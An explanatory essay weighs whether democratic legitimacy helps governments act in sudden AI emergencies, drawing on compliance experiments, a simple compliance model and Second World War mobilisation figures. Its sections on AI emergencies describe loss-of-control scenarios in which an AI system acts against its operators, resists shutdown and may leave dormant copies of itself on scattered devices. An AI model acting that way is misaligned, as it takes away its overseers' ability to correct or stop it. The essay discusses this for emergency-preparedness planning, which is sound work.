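# Does democratic legitimacy help or hinder a government in a sudden AI emergency?

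## Legitimacy, state capacity and what counts as a sudden AI emergency

Democratic legitimacy is a government's right to rule based on free elections, law and procedures that hold officials to account. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether the need for public consent helps or hinders elected governments in wars, epidemics and famines. The same question applies to AI emergencies, which may leave less time to respond. If an AI system slipped out of its company's control, or helped a small group attack a power grid or make a pathogen, a government might have only days or hours to act. This is no longer hypothetical, since in June 2026 a US government order took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline.

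The question is whether a government that its public accepts as rightful can act faster and enforce its decisions more firmly in such an emergency than a less trusted government that concentrates power in fewer hands.

### Two rival answers

On one view, a leader who has to carry a legislature, survive a court challenge and face the voters next year will move more slowly than one who only has to sign. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (Stasavage 2020) traces this pattern back a thousand years. When drought ruined the rice crop in China's Yangtze Valley in 1012, Emperor Zhenzong obtained thirty thousand bushels of a drought-resistant variety already grown in Fujian province and sent it to the stricken areas, with officials to teach people how to plant it. The famine eased. In England in 1315, where the king governed with a parliament, cold and rain destroyed the crops. Edward II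 tried to restrict prices and limit grain exports, but barons and localities could set their own policies, and the grain merchants seem to have done largely as they pleased. The Dutch Republic of the seventeenth century had many veto points, meaning people or bodies whose agreement a government needs before it can act. Single towns and provinces could refuse to pay for ships. Although the republic was richer than England, it lost to the English at sea in the summer of 1653, and its central assembly did not approve the money for ships until the following January.

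On the other view, consent gives a government information and obedience that force can't. When famine struck two Chinese provinces in 862, Emperor Yizong kept requisitioning their food for his armies in the south, and nobody could make him take notice. Edward II handled his famine badly, but he had no way of hiding it. On obedience, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, follow the political scientist Margaret Levi in pointing out that even keeping order and collecting taxes in a democracy depend on most people complying voluntarily. Consent may also last longer than fear or advantage, which matters in a long emergency. The sociologist Max Weber held that faith in a social order produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does.

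Stasavage doesn't say whether autocracies or democracies handle emergencies better. In his account, autocracies with capable administrations act quickly but can bury bad news, while democracies hear the bad news but struggle to act on it. The medieval comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much consent helps or hinders, because Edward lacked a bureaucracy as well as the power to act without consent. Even with Zhenzong's authority, he would still have had only a few dozen officials under his direct command. Consent, concentration of power and administrative reach tend to vary together in history, so any argument about one of them has to separate it from the others.

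### Legitimacy, trust and centralisation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". In the normative sense, a legitimate ruler has the right to rule. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to Weber, people believe that the ruler has that right. Democratic legitimacy belongs to the first sense. Perceived legitimacy, the second, is people's belief that an authority, democratic or not, has a claim on their obedience. Only this belief can directly cause people to obey. Elections can help in an emergency only indirectly, by producing that belief or by changing how the government behaves.

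Elections aren't the only source of belief in a government's legitimacy. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes political science's distinction between input legitimacy, which a government gains because people chose it, and output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. A dictatorship can have plenty of output legitimacy. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a related normative test, under which an authority is justified if people would do better by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. By that test, an unelected government would have some claim to obedience if it could see what a dangerous AI system was doing and the public could not.

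Trust in government is an expectation that the government will act competently and in people's interest. It differs from perceived legitimacy, because someone can think a government has every right to give orders and still expect it to govern badly. Surveys mostly measure trust, so a good deal of the evidence on emergencies is about trust even where the argument is about legitimacy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, says in its survey report *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) that trusted governments need less enforcement to get their policies accepted, but the report presents this as background and does not test it.

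Centralisation is how far a few people can make decisions without the agreement of others. A country can centralise within a day, and emergency powers exist for that purpose. They give leaders legal authority to bypass normal procedures or limit rights while a crisis lasts. In an early version, the senate and consuls of the Roman Republic could give one man exceptional authority over a single matter for a limited time. According to the most thorough recent account, this worked as intended for three centuries.

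Countries combine democracy and public trust in ways that the two rival answers don't allow for. Saudi Arabia, for example, appears to be a trusted autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it among the lowest-scoring countries in the world on an index that combines free elections with checks on the executive and the rule of law. Yet the public relations firm Edelman (2026) gave it 73 out of 100 on its trust index, against 38 for Japan and 42 for France. China, another of the least democratic countries, scored 80. These scores need cautious reading because Edelman averages trust in government with trust in business, the media and non-governmental organisations, and people who live under an autocracy may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The choice of measure can make a large difference. South Korea scored only 46 with Edelman, yet it is one of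 just eight countries where the OECD found that a majority had high or moderately high trust in the national government.

The United States is a democracy whose government few people trust. In September 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025). Using the OECD's differently worded question, Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* put the figure at 27%, which would rank the country 31st of 39. The United States is an imperfect example, because Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy. They find that its presidency rapidly gained power during 2025, while its elections remained largely unaffected. Chile is a clearer example of a democracy with low trust. Its voters regularly turn governments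 out, and 26% of its people trust the current one.

Stasavage suggests that decisions in South Korea and Taiwan are more centralised than in the United States, and both countries hold competitive elections. A finding about centralised governments therefore does not necessarily apply to dictatorships. Similarly, trust in a government may have nothing to do with elections, so findings about trusted governments may not be findings about democracy.

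### Two kinds of state power

State capacity, unlike centralisation, concerns what happens after a decision is made. Pahlka (2024), a writer on government reform at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, defines it as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) made a more precise distinction between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is a despot he calls the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded but has trouble getting at anyone out of her sight. A modern tax office has no such power over people's lives, but it can take tax from nearly everyone's wages before they are paid.

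The two powers vary independently, so Mann derived four types of state from them:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Rome, Assyria | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Edward II's England fits Mann's feudal type well. Zhenzong's China is harder to classify, since it looks imperial but managed to retrain farmers in a distant valley. Mann calls these categories ideal types and doesn't expect every state to fit neatly into one.

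Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If so, the rival answers concern different kinds of power. Consent may well reduce a government's despotic power, which is the kind the first answer is about, while increasing its infrastructural power. But Mann makes the comparison only in a parenthesis, qualifies it with "probably" and gives no figures.

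A democracy can also weaken its own infrastructural power. Pahlka describes US federal agencies in which launching a simple website needs approval from several layers of managers, and any one of them can stop it. She cites an official estimate that making a regulation through public notice and comment takes four years on average. These procedures built up from safeguards that each looked reasonable, without anyone voting for the overall result, and they slow a government down without making it more accountable to voters. Some of the delay that critics blame on democracy comes from such procedures, and a legislature could remove it without limiting anyone's right to vote or sue.

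Mann also argues that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weak in relation to dominant groups. If he is right, an elected government in an AI emergency might find it easier to make millions of citizens follow orders than a handful of very rich companies.

### What makes an AI emergency sudden

A sudden AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system causes severe harm, or creates an imminent danger of it, and the government needs to act within hours, days or weeks. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described such emergencies as time-sensitive threats to national security and drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The time limit excludes slower harms such as job losses, however serious.

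The definition covers four classes of threat from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026): power concentration, loss of control, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. Power concentration means that a person or group uses AI to gain a dangerous degree of power over everyone else. If that group is the government, a public in the habit of obeying it is part of the danger.

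Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wider definition suits a study of governments better because officials will usually have to act before they know how hard it will be to regain control. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual over-dependence on AI as a form of loss of control, but it is not a sudden emergency.

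Speed sets these emergencies apart from most earlier ones. An industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas a malfunctioning AI system could spread disruption across connected networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some losses of control could happen too fast for humans to decide on a response. In such cases, it would make little difference whether the government was democratic.

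Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out what a government would need to be able to do. They listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. They then collected just under thirty scenarios across the four classes, chosen for variety rather than likelihood. For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater judges whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could use it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much damage it would do.

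Four of the paper's own five authors rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no capability received more than two ratings. Up to 12 of the 13 were judged indispensable at the same time in loss-of-control scenarios, but few were in biological scenarios. The paper infers that having only some of these capabilities might in effect be the same as having none. The count is partly a product of the method, because a capability qualifies as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so almost every capability in a long chain of dependencies will qualify. Still, it is hard to dispute that detecting a runaway system achieves little if the government can't cut it off. None of the criteria covers whether people would obey the government.

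In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. Scenarios required more than a competent government could improvise in 62% of the pairs for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. The figures were lower for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can handle part of the response. With so few raters, these percentages are only illustrative, but Chatham House, the London think tank, also expects pure improvisation to take too long in an AI crisis.

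If that is right, much of a government's speed in an emergency depends on laws, contracts and training put in place years earlier, when slow parliamentary debate does little harm. That ought to favour democracies, but voters may not support the spending. Stasavage reviews evidence that American voters reward politicians for spending on disaster relief, and finds none that they reward spending on prevention. In 1976 President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza strain. The strain turned out to be mild, and critics on both left and right attacked him for the campaign.

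### The steps of a response and the people who must obey

Gruetzemacher breaks a response to loss of control into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat and recovery, a sequence close to the one that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer security incidents. Those stages follow the machine. A government also has to move people, and for that purpose six steps are more useful:

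1. Detect. Somebody has to notice the danger, establish that it is real and tell the people in charge. The evidence may sit inside a private company, and it may be hard to tell at first that an AI system is the cause.
2. Decide. This is where veto points bite.
3. Order. The government needs legal authority over whoever can act, and needs to know who that is.
4. Obtain obedience.
5. Keep it up. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts everyone back where they started, and that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. Measures might have to last a good deal longer than the alarm.
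6. Stop. Somebody has to end the measures when the danger has passed, or when it turns out that there was none. A government that can't admit a mistake will do badly here however fast it was at the start.

Governments can settle some of these steps beforehand. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, modelled on the trading halts that stop a falling stock market. With a circuit-breaker, governments decide on and order the response before the emergency begins. Against a system that is actively resisting, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation under human authority instead, so governments have to take these steps during the emergency.

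Obedience at the fourth and fifth steps may have to come from three groups of very different sizes. Officials are the first people an order reaches, and it is easy to assume they will obey. But they can lose a week even when they obey fully, as well as by refusing. Pahlka describes compliance officers who make federal software teams apply all of some three hundred security controls, though the law lets the teams choose among them, because nobody higher up wants to answer for leaving one out.

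The second group consists of the developers that train and operate advanced AI models and the cloud providers whose data centres run them. If a model exists only on a few companies' computers, these may be the only people outside government whose cooperation matters, and a minister could phone them all in a morning. They also know far more than the minister does about what they are switching off, and Mengesha and colleagues rated capabilities that touch this private infrastructure as harder to improvise than others. The group stays small only while the model's files remain on those companies' computers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to help protect those files. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot recall it once it is released.

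Widespread public consent ought to matter most when the danger has spread or the remedy is very blunt, because the police cannot enforce an order on everyone. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down networks and power supplies, which would disrupt hospitals and food deliveries and endanger people on life-support equipment. A biological attack could require millions of people to stay at home or accept a vaccine. The value of consent is much less obvious when the order goes to three companies, although their staff, their customers and the courts may all affect how long it holds.

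## Experiments on whether legitimacy makes people obey

Consent can help in an emergency only if people obey an authority partly because they accept its right to give orders. Decades of survey research suggest that they do. Much of it concerns procedural justice, the theory that people defer to police, courts and governments that act honestly, decide openly and let them have their say. *A Network Approach to Compliance* summarises research that generally finds people comply more when they see the rules and the authorities as legitimate. Tyler et al. (2015) argued for policing that relies on willing deference, after heavy public spending on surveillance and sanctions had produced mixed results.

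Surveys can't show whether legitimacy makes people obey. Governments that people trust also tend to be competent and well funded, so they are better at catching offenders and their rules are more often worth following. Obedience can also make a government seem legitimate, because someone who has spent a month obeying an unpleasant order has a motive to decide that the government deserved to be obeyed. Legitimacy is also hard to measure. *Revitalizing Legitimacy*, Political Science Now's announcement of a roundtable for political scientists, calls a crisp empirical version of the concept "surprisingly elusive". Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing one feature of an authority at random and watching what people do.

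### Enforcers who profit from punishing

Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Everyone gains if everyone pays, but each player does best by holding back while the others pay. One player acted as the authority and could punish one of the others, the "citizens", after they had contributed. The remaining citizens could then help or hinder the authority, and the researchers used that choice to measure legitimacy.

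Dickson and colleagues varied how authorities were paid and how clearly citizens could observe their decisions. Some authorities drew a fixed salary, while others gained personally from the penalties they collected. When citizens could see the decisions clearly, they were more willing to help a salaried authority than one who profited from penalties, even after the researchers controlled for citizens' own material incentives. Less transparency reduced support for salaried authorities but not for the others. Perhaps citizens who know that an official profits from penalties already suspect the motive and learn little more by watching.

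No one in this game was elected. The experiment studies how perceived legitimacy depends on pay and openness, which almost any kind of government could arrange. It also measures help from bystanders, which isn't quite the same as obedience by people under orders. In an AI emergency, the bystander might be an engineer deciding whether to tell investigators about a forgotten copy of a model.

In *Identifying legitimacy*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) studied obedience itself. The effect of legitimacy on obedience is hard to isolate because whatever strengthens people's sense of duty towards an authority usually also changes their material incentives. Suppose a police force stops fining innocent people. Its rules now seem fairer, which may make people feel more obliged to follow them. But people also have a stronger financial reason to obey, because those who do no longer risk a fine. If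 offending then falls, either change could be the cause.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested how people respond to a punisher who profits from punishing. One player received $20 and could keep it or split it evenly with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared, and in some versions earned a bonus for doing so. In a single-round experiment with 950 participants, the odds of sharing were about a third lower with a paid punisher than with no punisher. An unpaid punisher made no difference.

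In a 12-round version with 668 participants, paid punishers punished 72% of selfish decisions, against 51% for unpaid punishers, but they also punished 23% of fair decisions, against 8%. Sharing lowered a player's chance of being punished by 49 percentage points with paid punishers and 43 with unpaid ones, so a purely calculating player had, if anything, more reason to share under the paid ones. Players still shared less when the punisher was paid. This difference appeared in the first round, before the paid punishers had done anything, so it could have reflected how players expected them to behave. To test this, Alam and Rai told another 994 players that they faced a paid or an unpaid punisher, and had a program always punish selfishness and never punish sharing. Sharing rose in both groups over eight rounds, but the gap between them didn't close.

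In a further experiment, punishers could act only against players who had kept all the money, and it no longer mattered whether the punisher was paid. The players may mainly have feared unfair fines, a worry more about money than about rightful authority. Alam and Rai think the restriction also made clear to players what conduct was expected. Either way, limiting what the enforcer could punish made up for a suspect motive, and a legislature can write such a limit into an emergency law years ahead.

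The pattern has also appeared outside online experiments. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee instead of benefiting from the punishment.

### Authorities that people choose

The most direct test of elections comes from Uganda. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* reports experiments in which 1,541 farmers from 50 communities contributed to public goods under leaders who could impose sanctions. Farmers contributed more when they had such a leader, and those who had elected their leader contributed more than those whose leader was chosen by lottery. This is good evidence that how a leader gets power affects cooperation. It is weaker evidence about legitimacy, because an election gives the leader a mandate but also selects someone the group expects to do the job well, and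 who may be better at it.

Consent can also produce centralisation. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to someone else. Groups failed to overcome free riding when players could only punish one another individually. They sustained cooperation when players could transfer that power, because cooperators who didn't punish chose to give their power to players who were willing to, which created a strong enforcer.

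People sometimes choose enforcers who leave them worse off. In another of Alam and Rai's experiments, 399 players on the receiving end of the $20 decision were told to maximise their own earnings and could choose which kind of punisher to play with. Of these players, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, a third chose no punisher and 24.5% chose an unpaid one. The preference for paid and severe punishers cut the receivers' payouts by about 20% compared with having no punisher.

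An elected body can also lose perceived legitimacy between elections. In January 2025, Alam and Rai (2025), in *Knowledge of politician stock trading reduces congressional legitimacy*, had 506 US citizens read about either the profits that members of Congress had made by trading shares or the members' educational backgrounds. Those who read about the profits rated Congress's legitimacy at 3.36, against 4.13 in the other group. Their willingness to comply with its laws was 4.93 against 5.21, a difference that accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the answers. Congress had the same electoral mandate in both groups, so the experiment shows how far perceived legitimacy can fall without any change in democratic legitimacy, and how little stated obedience may fall with it.

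### When people disagree with the order

The evidence is less favorable to procedural justice when orders are unpopular, as emergency orders can be. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025), 528 people read about a man whom the police had punished with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a disruptive protest in a park. He was protesting against government corruption in one version and against laws that ban cruelty to animals in the other. Those who read the corruption version rated the legitimacy of the police lower (3.15 out of 7, against 4.50) and were less willing to comply with that police force in future (4.78 against 5.49). In a second experiment, with 414 people, punishing the popular protest also reduced stated willingness to respect the park's closing hours, from 5.93 to 5.48.

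A third experiment, with 608 people, also varied the reputation of the police. Some participants read that the force was widely respected for its transparency and fairness, others that it was often criticised for corruption and bias. The good reputation raised perceived legitimacy from 3.48 to 4.10 but had no effect on willingness to comply. Alam and Rai also found no significant effect on compliance among 272 people with criminal records, or in a milder story about leaflets on littering.

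Alam and Rai conclude that punishing an act people approve of lowers the punisher's legitimacy, which in turn lowers compliance. Their numbers don't fit this very well. In the third experiment, each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to comply. If legitimacy were the cause, the good reputation should have added roughly 0.3 points of compliance, but it added nothing. People who approve of what a police force punishes may both call it legitimate and expect to obey it, without either judgement causing the other. The legitimacy score also averages answers about trust and fairness with answers about legitimacy.

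Alam and Rai acknowledge that their stories shifted moral judgements more than their descriptions of reputation shifted legitimacy, which biases the comparison against procedure. They also relied on what participants, mostly white Americans, said they would do.

An online experiment with fifty realistic rules, presented in 2025, gave a different result. Participants were more likely to endorse and comply with the same rule if it came from a legitimate authority, whether the rule was good or bad. The researchers hypothesize that people infer a rule's purpose partly from who made it. A night-time curfew might seem protective if one government imposes it and controlling if another does. But the researchers defined a legitimate authority as impartial, competent and benevolent, which is close to what would count as a trusted authority in most surveys.

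An earlier experiment that Alam and Rai describe may help reconcile these results. Americans imagined a Supreme Court ruling on abortion, and the researchers varied whether people had a voice in the decision. Having a voice made the ruling seem more legitimate only to people without strong moral convictions about abortion. Few people have moral convictions about which servers a company may run, so fair procedure might raise the perceived legitimacy of an order to switch off a model more than that of a vaccine mandate.

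### Small stakes and small effects

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the participants had little to lose. Some of the vignette studies paid people 25 cents to read about a fictional police officer, and players in the games could win at most a few dollars or a $20 lottery prize. Even with such low stakes, several of the effects on obedience are small.

*On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority* (Jackson 2015) used data from a randomised trial of procedurally just policing with real police, and found that compliance was associated with both a felt duty to obey and a belief that the justice system was morally appropriate. The trial randomised the style of policing but couldn't randomise what people believed about it, so the link between belief and compliance is still a correlation, much as it would be in a survey. The theory is that fair treatment improves people's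 opinions of the police, and that better opinions lead to better conduct. A trial of this sort can firmly support only the first of these steps.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) offers the best reply to the objection about stakes. It reports a series of experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while a stock of 20 money units fell by one every second. The rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. The sums were small, but 55–70% of participants waited and gave up about half of their possible earnings, even though they were anonymous, the rule was pointless and breaking it hurt nobody. Repeating the task in a university laboratory gave a similar rate.

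In a further set of experiments, jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, which raised the share who waited from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance of losing all the money for jumping raised it only to 62%, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. Felt obligation had a large effect on compliance, and weak enforcement added almost nothing. However, Gächter and colleagues didn't vary who issued the rule, so their results show that people feel obliged to follow rules, but not that they would feel more obliged to obey a more legitimate government.

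### A simple model of compliance

These findings fit into a short formula. A person complies when

p × F + L ≥ c

Here p is the chance that the authority catches someone who disobeys, F is the penalty and c is the cost of complying. L is felt obligation, measured as the amount of money a person would give up out of duty alone. Perceived legitimacy works by raising L.

Suppose the authority catches 1% of offenders and fines them 1,000, so the expected fine (p × F) is 10. Suppose also that the cost of complying is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 100. If nobody feels any obligation, only the 10% of people whose cost is 10 or less will comply. If everyone feels an obligation worth 30, the threshold rises to 40, and 40% will comply. To reach 40% without that obligation, the authority would have to catch 4% of offenders or raise the fine to 4,000.

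| Chance of detection | Comply when L = 0 | Comply when L = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 4% | 40% | 70% |
| 7% | 70% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Felt obligation raises compliance by 30 percentage points when the chance of detection is at most 7%, but has no effect once it reaches 10%. Suppose a single AI company is ordered to switch off a model. Complying would cost 20 million, the penalty for refusing is 100 million, and inspectors in the data centre have a 95% chance of noticing a refusal. The expected penalty is 95 million, so the company complies even if its managers think the government has no right to give the order. Legitimacy matters most where many people must obey and the authority can check only a few of them.

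The formula also shows why the objection about stakes matters. If the cost of complying ran from 0 to 1,000, as it might when an order closes people's businesses, the same felt obligation of 30 would raise compliance only from 1% to 4%. Legitimacy would then matter in serious emergencies only if felt obligation, L, grew with the size of the sacrifice. The Red Cross result is weak evidence that obligation grows when disobedience hurts others, but it concerns only one dollar.

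L also depends on what other people do. Gächter and colleagues found that 36% of participants would follow the rule if hardly anyone else did and 60% if nearly everyone did. Each 10-point fall in other people's compliance therefore lowers a person's own by roughly 3 points. If a scandal directly lowered compliance by 5 points, the knock-on effects would bring the total drop to about 7. Levi's idea of contingent consent, that people obey on condition that the government is fair and others do their share, assumes a similar dependence. This dependence partly answers the complaint that the effects are small, since small changes in each person can add up when people watch one another.

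The terms on the left of the formula can also affect one another. According to *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, enforcement may reduce voluntary support where trust in government is weak. In the example above, raising detection from 1% to 2% adds 10 to the threshold, but if the extra policing cuts felt obligation from 30 to 15, compliance falls from 40% to 35%.

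Legal philosophers pose a deeper challenge by arguing that a legal norm gives people a reason to stop weighing costs and benefits. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024) tested this idea in a game in which one player divides money and can look up some initially hidden payoffs. When an authoritative norm applied, participants followed it without looking up information they thought important when there was no norm. The norm's content made no difference. If people treat emergency orders the same way, they may obey faster than the formula implies but also be slower to notice that an order is a mistake.

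The model has no term for time or for error, so a late or mistaken order counts as a success if everyone obeys it. It also omits most of what a company might do besides obeying or refusing, such as suing and keeping its AI model running until a court decides, moving its operations to another country, or lobbying politicians to withdraw the order. The chance of detection, p, also depends on the regulator. If its inspectors can't tell whether an AI model is still running, p is close to zero even when there is only one company to watch. The government then has to rely on the company's own engineers to report a breach, so whether they think the order is rightful matters again.

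## War economies of democracies and dictatorships, 1914 to 1945

The two world wars give a rough idea of how quickly a whole society responds when its government demands large sacrifices, which laboratory games can't show. Democracies and dictatorships alike had to move workers, food and factories from civilian to military use, and economic historians have estimated how much they moved. These estimates can be used to compare forms of government and, less precisely, degrees of centralisation, but they don't measure public trust.

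### How far each country went

The usual measure is military spending as a percentage of national income. The economic historian Mark Harrison compiled it for six great powers of the Second World War in *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998):

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
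| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

In 1943 the share was close to half in the United States and Japan, more than half in Britain, and about two thirds in Germany and the Soviet Union. In Fascist Italy it never rose above 23%.

The Soviet row uses constant pre-war prices, while the others use the prices of each year. Suppose a country makes 50 tanks and 50 tonnes of grain, each priced at 1, so that half its output is military. If the price of a tank then halves and the price of grain doubles, the military share falls to 20%, though the country is making the same things. Soviet prices moved in this direction during the war, so the Soviet share would be much smaller at current prices. Current prices are better for measuring what a country was giving up at the time,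 and constant prices for measuring how the volume of arms changed.

Foreign aid also complicates the comparison. The United States counted the weapons it gave its allies as its own military spending, and the allies then counted them again. An earlier article, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988), separates the military resources each country used from those it paid for itself. It uses a narrower definition of national income, which makes all the percentages higher. In 1943 Germany and the Soviet Union each used military resources worth 76% of national income, but financed only 60% and 58% at home. Germany took the rest from the countries it had conquered. The United States financed 53% and Britain 47%. The two dictatorships still financed a larger share than either democracy, but their lead over the United States was only five to seven points, compared with 29 points for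 resources used.

### Speed and head starts

A country's military spending can peak too late to help. Japan devoted three quarters of its income to the war in 1944, and its economy collapsed soon afterwards. Harrison compared the speed of mobilisation by finding the two years in which each country moved the largest share of its income from civilian to military use. The Soviet Union moved 44% between 1940 and 1942. Japan moved 43%, but only between 1942 and 1944. Britain moved 38% and Germany 29% between 1939 and 1941, the United States moved 31 or 32% between 1941 and 1943, and Italy moved 15%.

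Germany's figure is fairly low because it had started rearming early. From 1935 to 1939 it made as many munitions as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States combined. By 1938 it was spending a sixth of its national income on the military, while Britain was spending 7%. Until March of that year, the British government would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade. The Soviet Union also rearmed heavily, and spent perhaps 20% of its national income on defence in 1940, the year before Germany attacked it. Dictatorships were better at preparing for war in peacetime, at least when their leaders expected or intended to fight one. Within a year of the war's start, Britain was spending a larger share of its income on the military than Germany was.

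### British plans and American agencies

Between the wars, British officials studied what had gone wrong in 1914–18, when the country had prepared too little and relied too much on volunteers. *World War II* (Harrison 2019), a set of lecture notes, lists what they planned. In 1932 they identified control of food supplies and prices as the key to controlling inflation, and a 1936 scheme called for a food controller with full powers, a plan for each foodstuff and arrangements for air attack. Nearly all of this was ready when war broke out. Their labour plan, settled in 1922, called for universal liability to military service, a list of protected occupations and a ministry to decide between competing claims on workers. Parliament passed the first of these in May 1939. The government also built "shadow factories" that could expand arms production in a war.

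The need for consent limited these plans in one respect. Officials had concluded in 1929 that wage controls were essential, but the government went to war without them because it feared workers would resist.

Britain then ran most of its war economy through committees. The main exception was Lord Beaverbrook, Churchill's Minister of Aircraft Production, who believed that "Committees take the punch out of war". He got much of the credit for the fighters that won the Battle of Britain, but according to Harrison, later research suggests that the factories, aircraft designs and production programmes he inherited may have mattered more.

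The United States had plans too, but President Franklin Roosevelt didn't use them. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, describes the agencies that he tried instead:

| Began work | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | War Resources Board | Endorsed most of the military's plan; Roosevelt disbanded it in November |
| May 1940 | Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | Had no formal leader and no authority |
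| January 1941 | Office of Production Management | Had two heads and no control over civilian production |
| September 1941 | Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | Could not make its decisions stick |
| January 1942 | War Production Board | Had broad powers, but left weapons buying to the army and navy |
| May 1943 | Office of War Mobilization | Settled disputes between agencies with the president's full backing |

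Some of this delay came from democratic politics. The military's plan needed sweeping new laws, which Roosevelt thought Congress was not ready to pass. Trade unions, farmers' representatives and many of his own supporters opposed the plan, and he faced an election in 1940. Manufacturers preferred selling to civilians. In July 1941 one agency ordered cuts in car production, and another, staffed largely by industrialists, fought the order until Roosevelt stepped in. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December changed minds, and the last civilian car left the production line two months later, on 10 February 1942.

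But Roosevelt also liked to set up rival agencies and disliked giving anyone unified authority. These habits are not unique to democracies. Hitler similarly divided the German economy among competing ministers and party bosses. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, saw after 1941 that this no longer worked and asked for central control of resources, but never fully got it. Even Stalin's government took eighteen months to build a coordinated war economy. At first, a few powerful men each ran an industry by decree, while managers and workers converted factories to war production without waiting for orders.

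Both the American and the Soviet governments eventually corrected these mistakes. Senator Harry Truman's committee investigated the American muddle in public and threatened to create a single authority by law if the president didn't. Roosevelt then set up the Office of War Mobilization, which started with a staff of ten and succeeded largely because he refused to overrule it. Public criticism helped, but the process took almost four years. Stalin had centralised control by the end of 1942 without any such committee.

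American military spending rose fastest while mobilization was still disorganized. Its share of the economy went from 11% to 31% in 1942, well before anyone was fully in charge. By the middle of that year, the government had placed contracts worth more than the whole economy had produced in 1941. Army officers warned that they would end up with tanks without guns and planes without bomb sights.

### Wealth and political institutions

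The United States could absorb this waste because it was rich. In 1917 the German interior minister had made almost the same complaint about half-finished factories with no coal or workers, but in Germany the waste fed an economic decline that weakened its armies. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, argues that wealth explains most of the differences between countries in both wars. GDP per head before the war accounts for about three fifths of the variation in how far each economy grew or shrank during it. Pre-war income, distance from the fighting and the Soviet command economy together account for over four fifths of the variation in how much income governments shifted to war in the first year. Harrison concludes that little remains for leadership, governance or culture to explain.

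Harrison traces the advantage of rich countries mainly to farming. When war began, factories in poor countries stopped making the cloth and tools that peasants used to buy, so the peasants stopped selling food. Governments then tried to buy grain at low fixed prices, which worsened the shortages. In Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany, the towns went hungry during the First World War, and all three monarchies fell. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more, and the farmers grew more. By 1941 Stalin had forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms, where they could no longer withhold their grain, so the army and the war workers ate first and the peasants got what was left. Coercion could replace payment, but the peasants suffered terribly.

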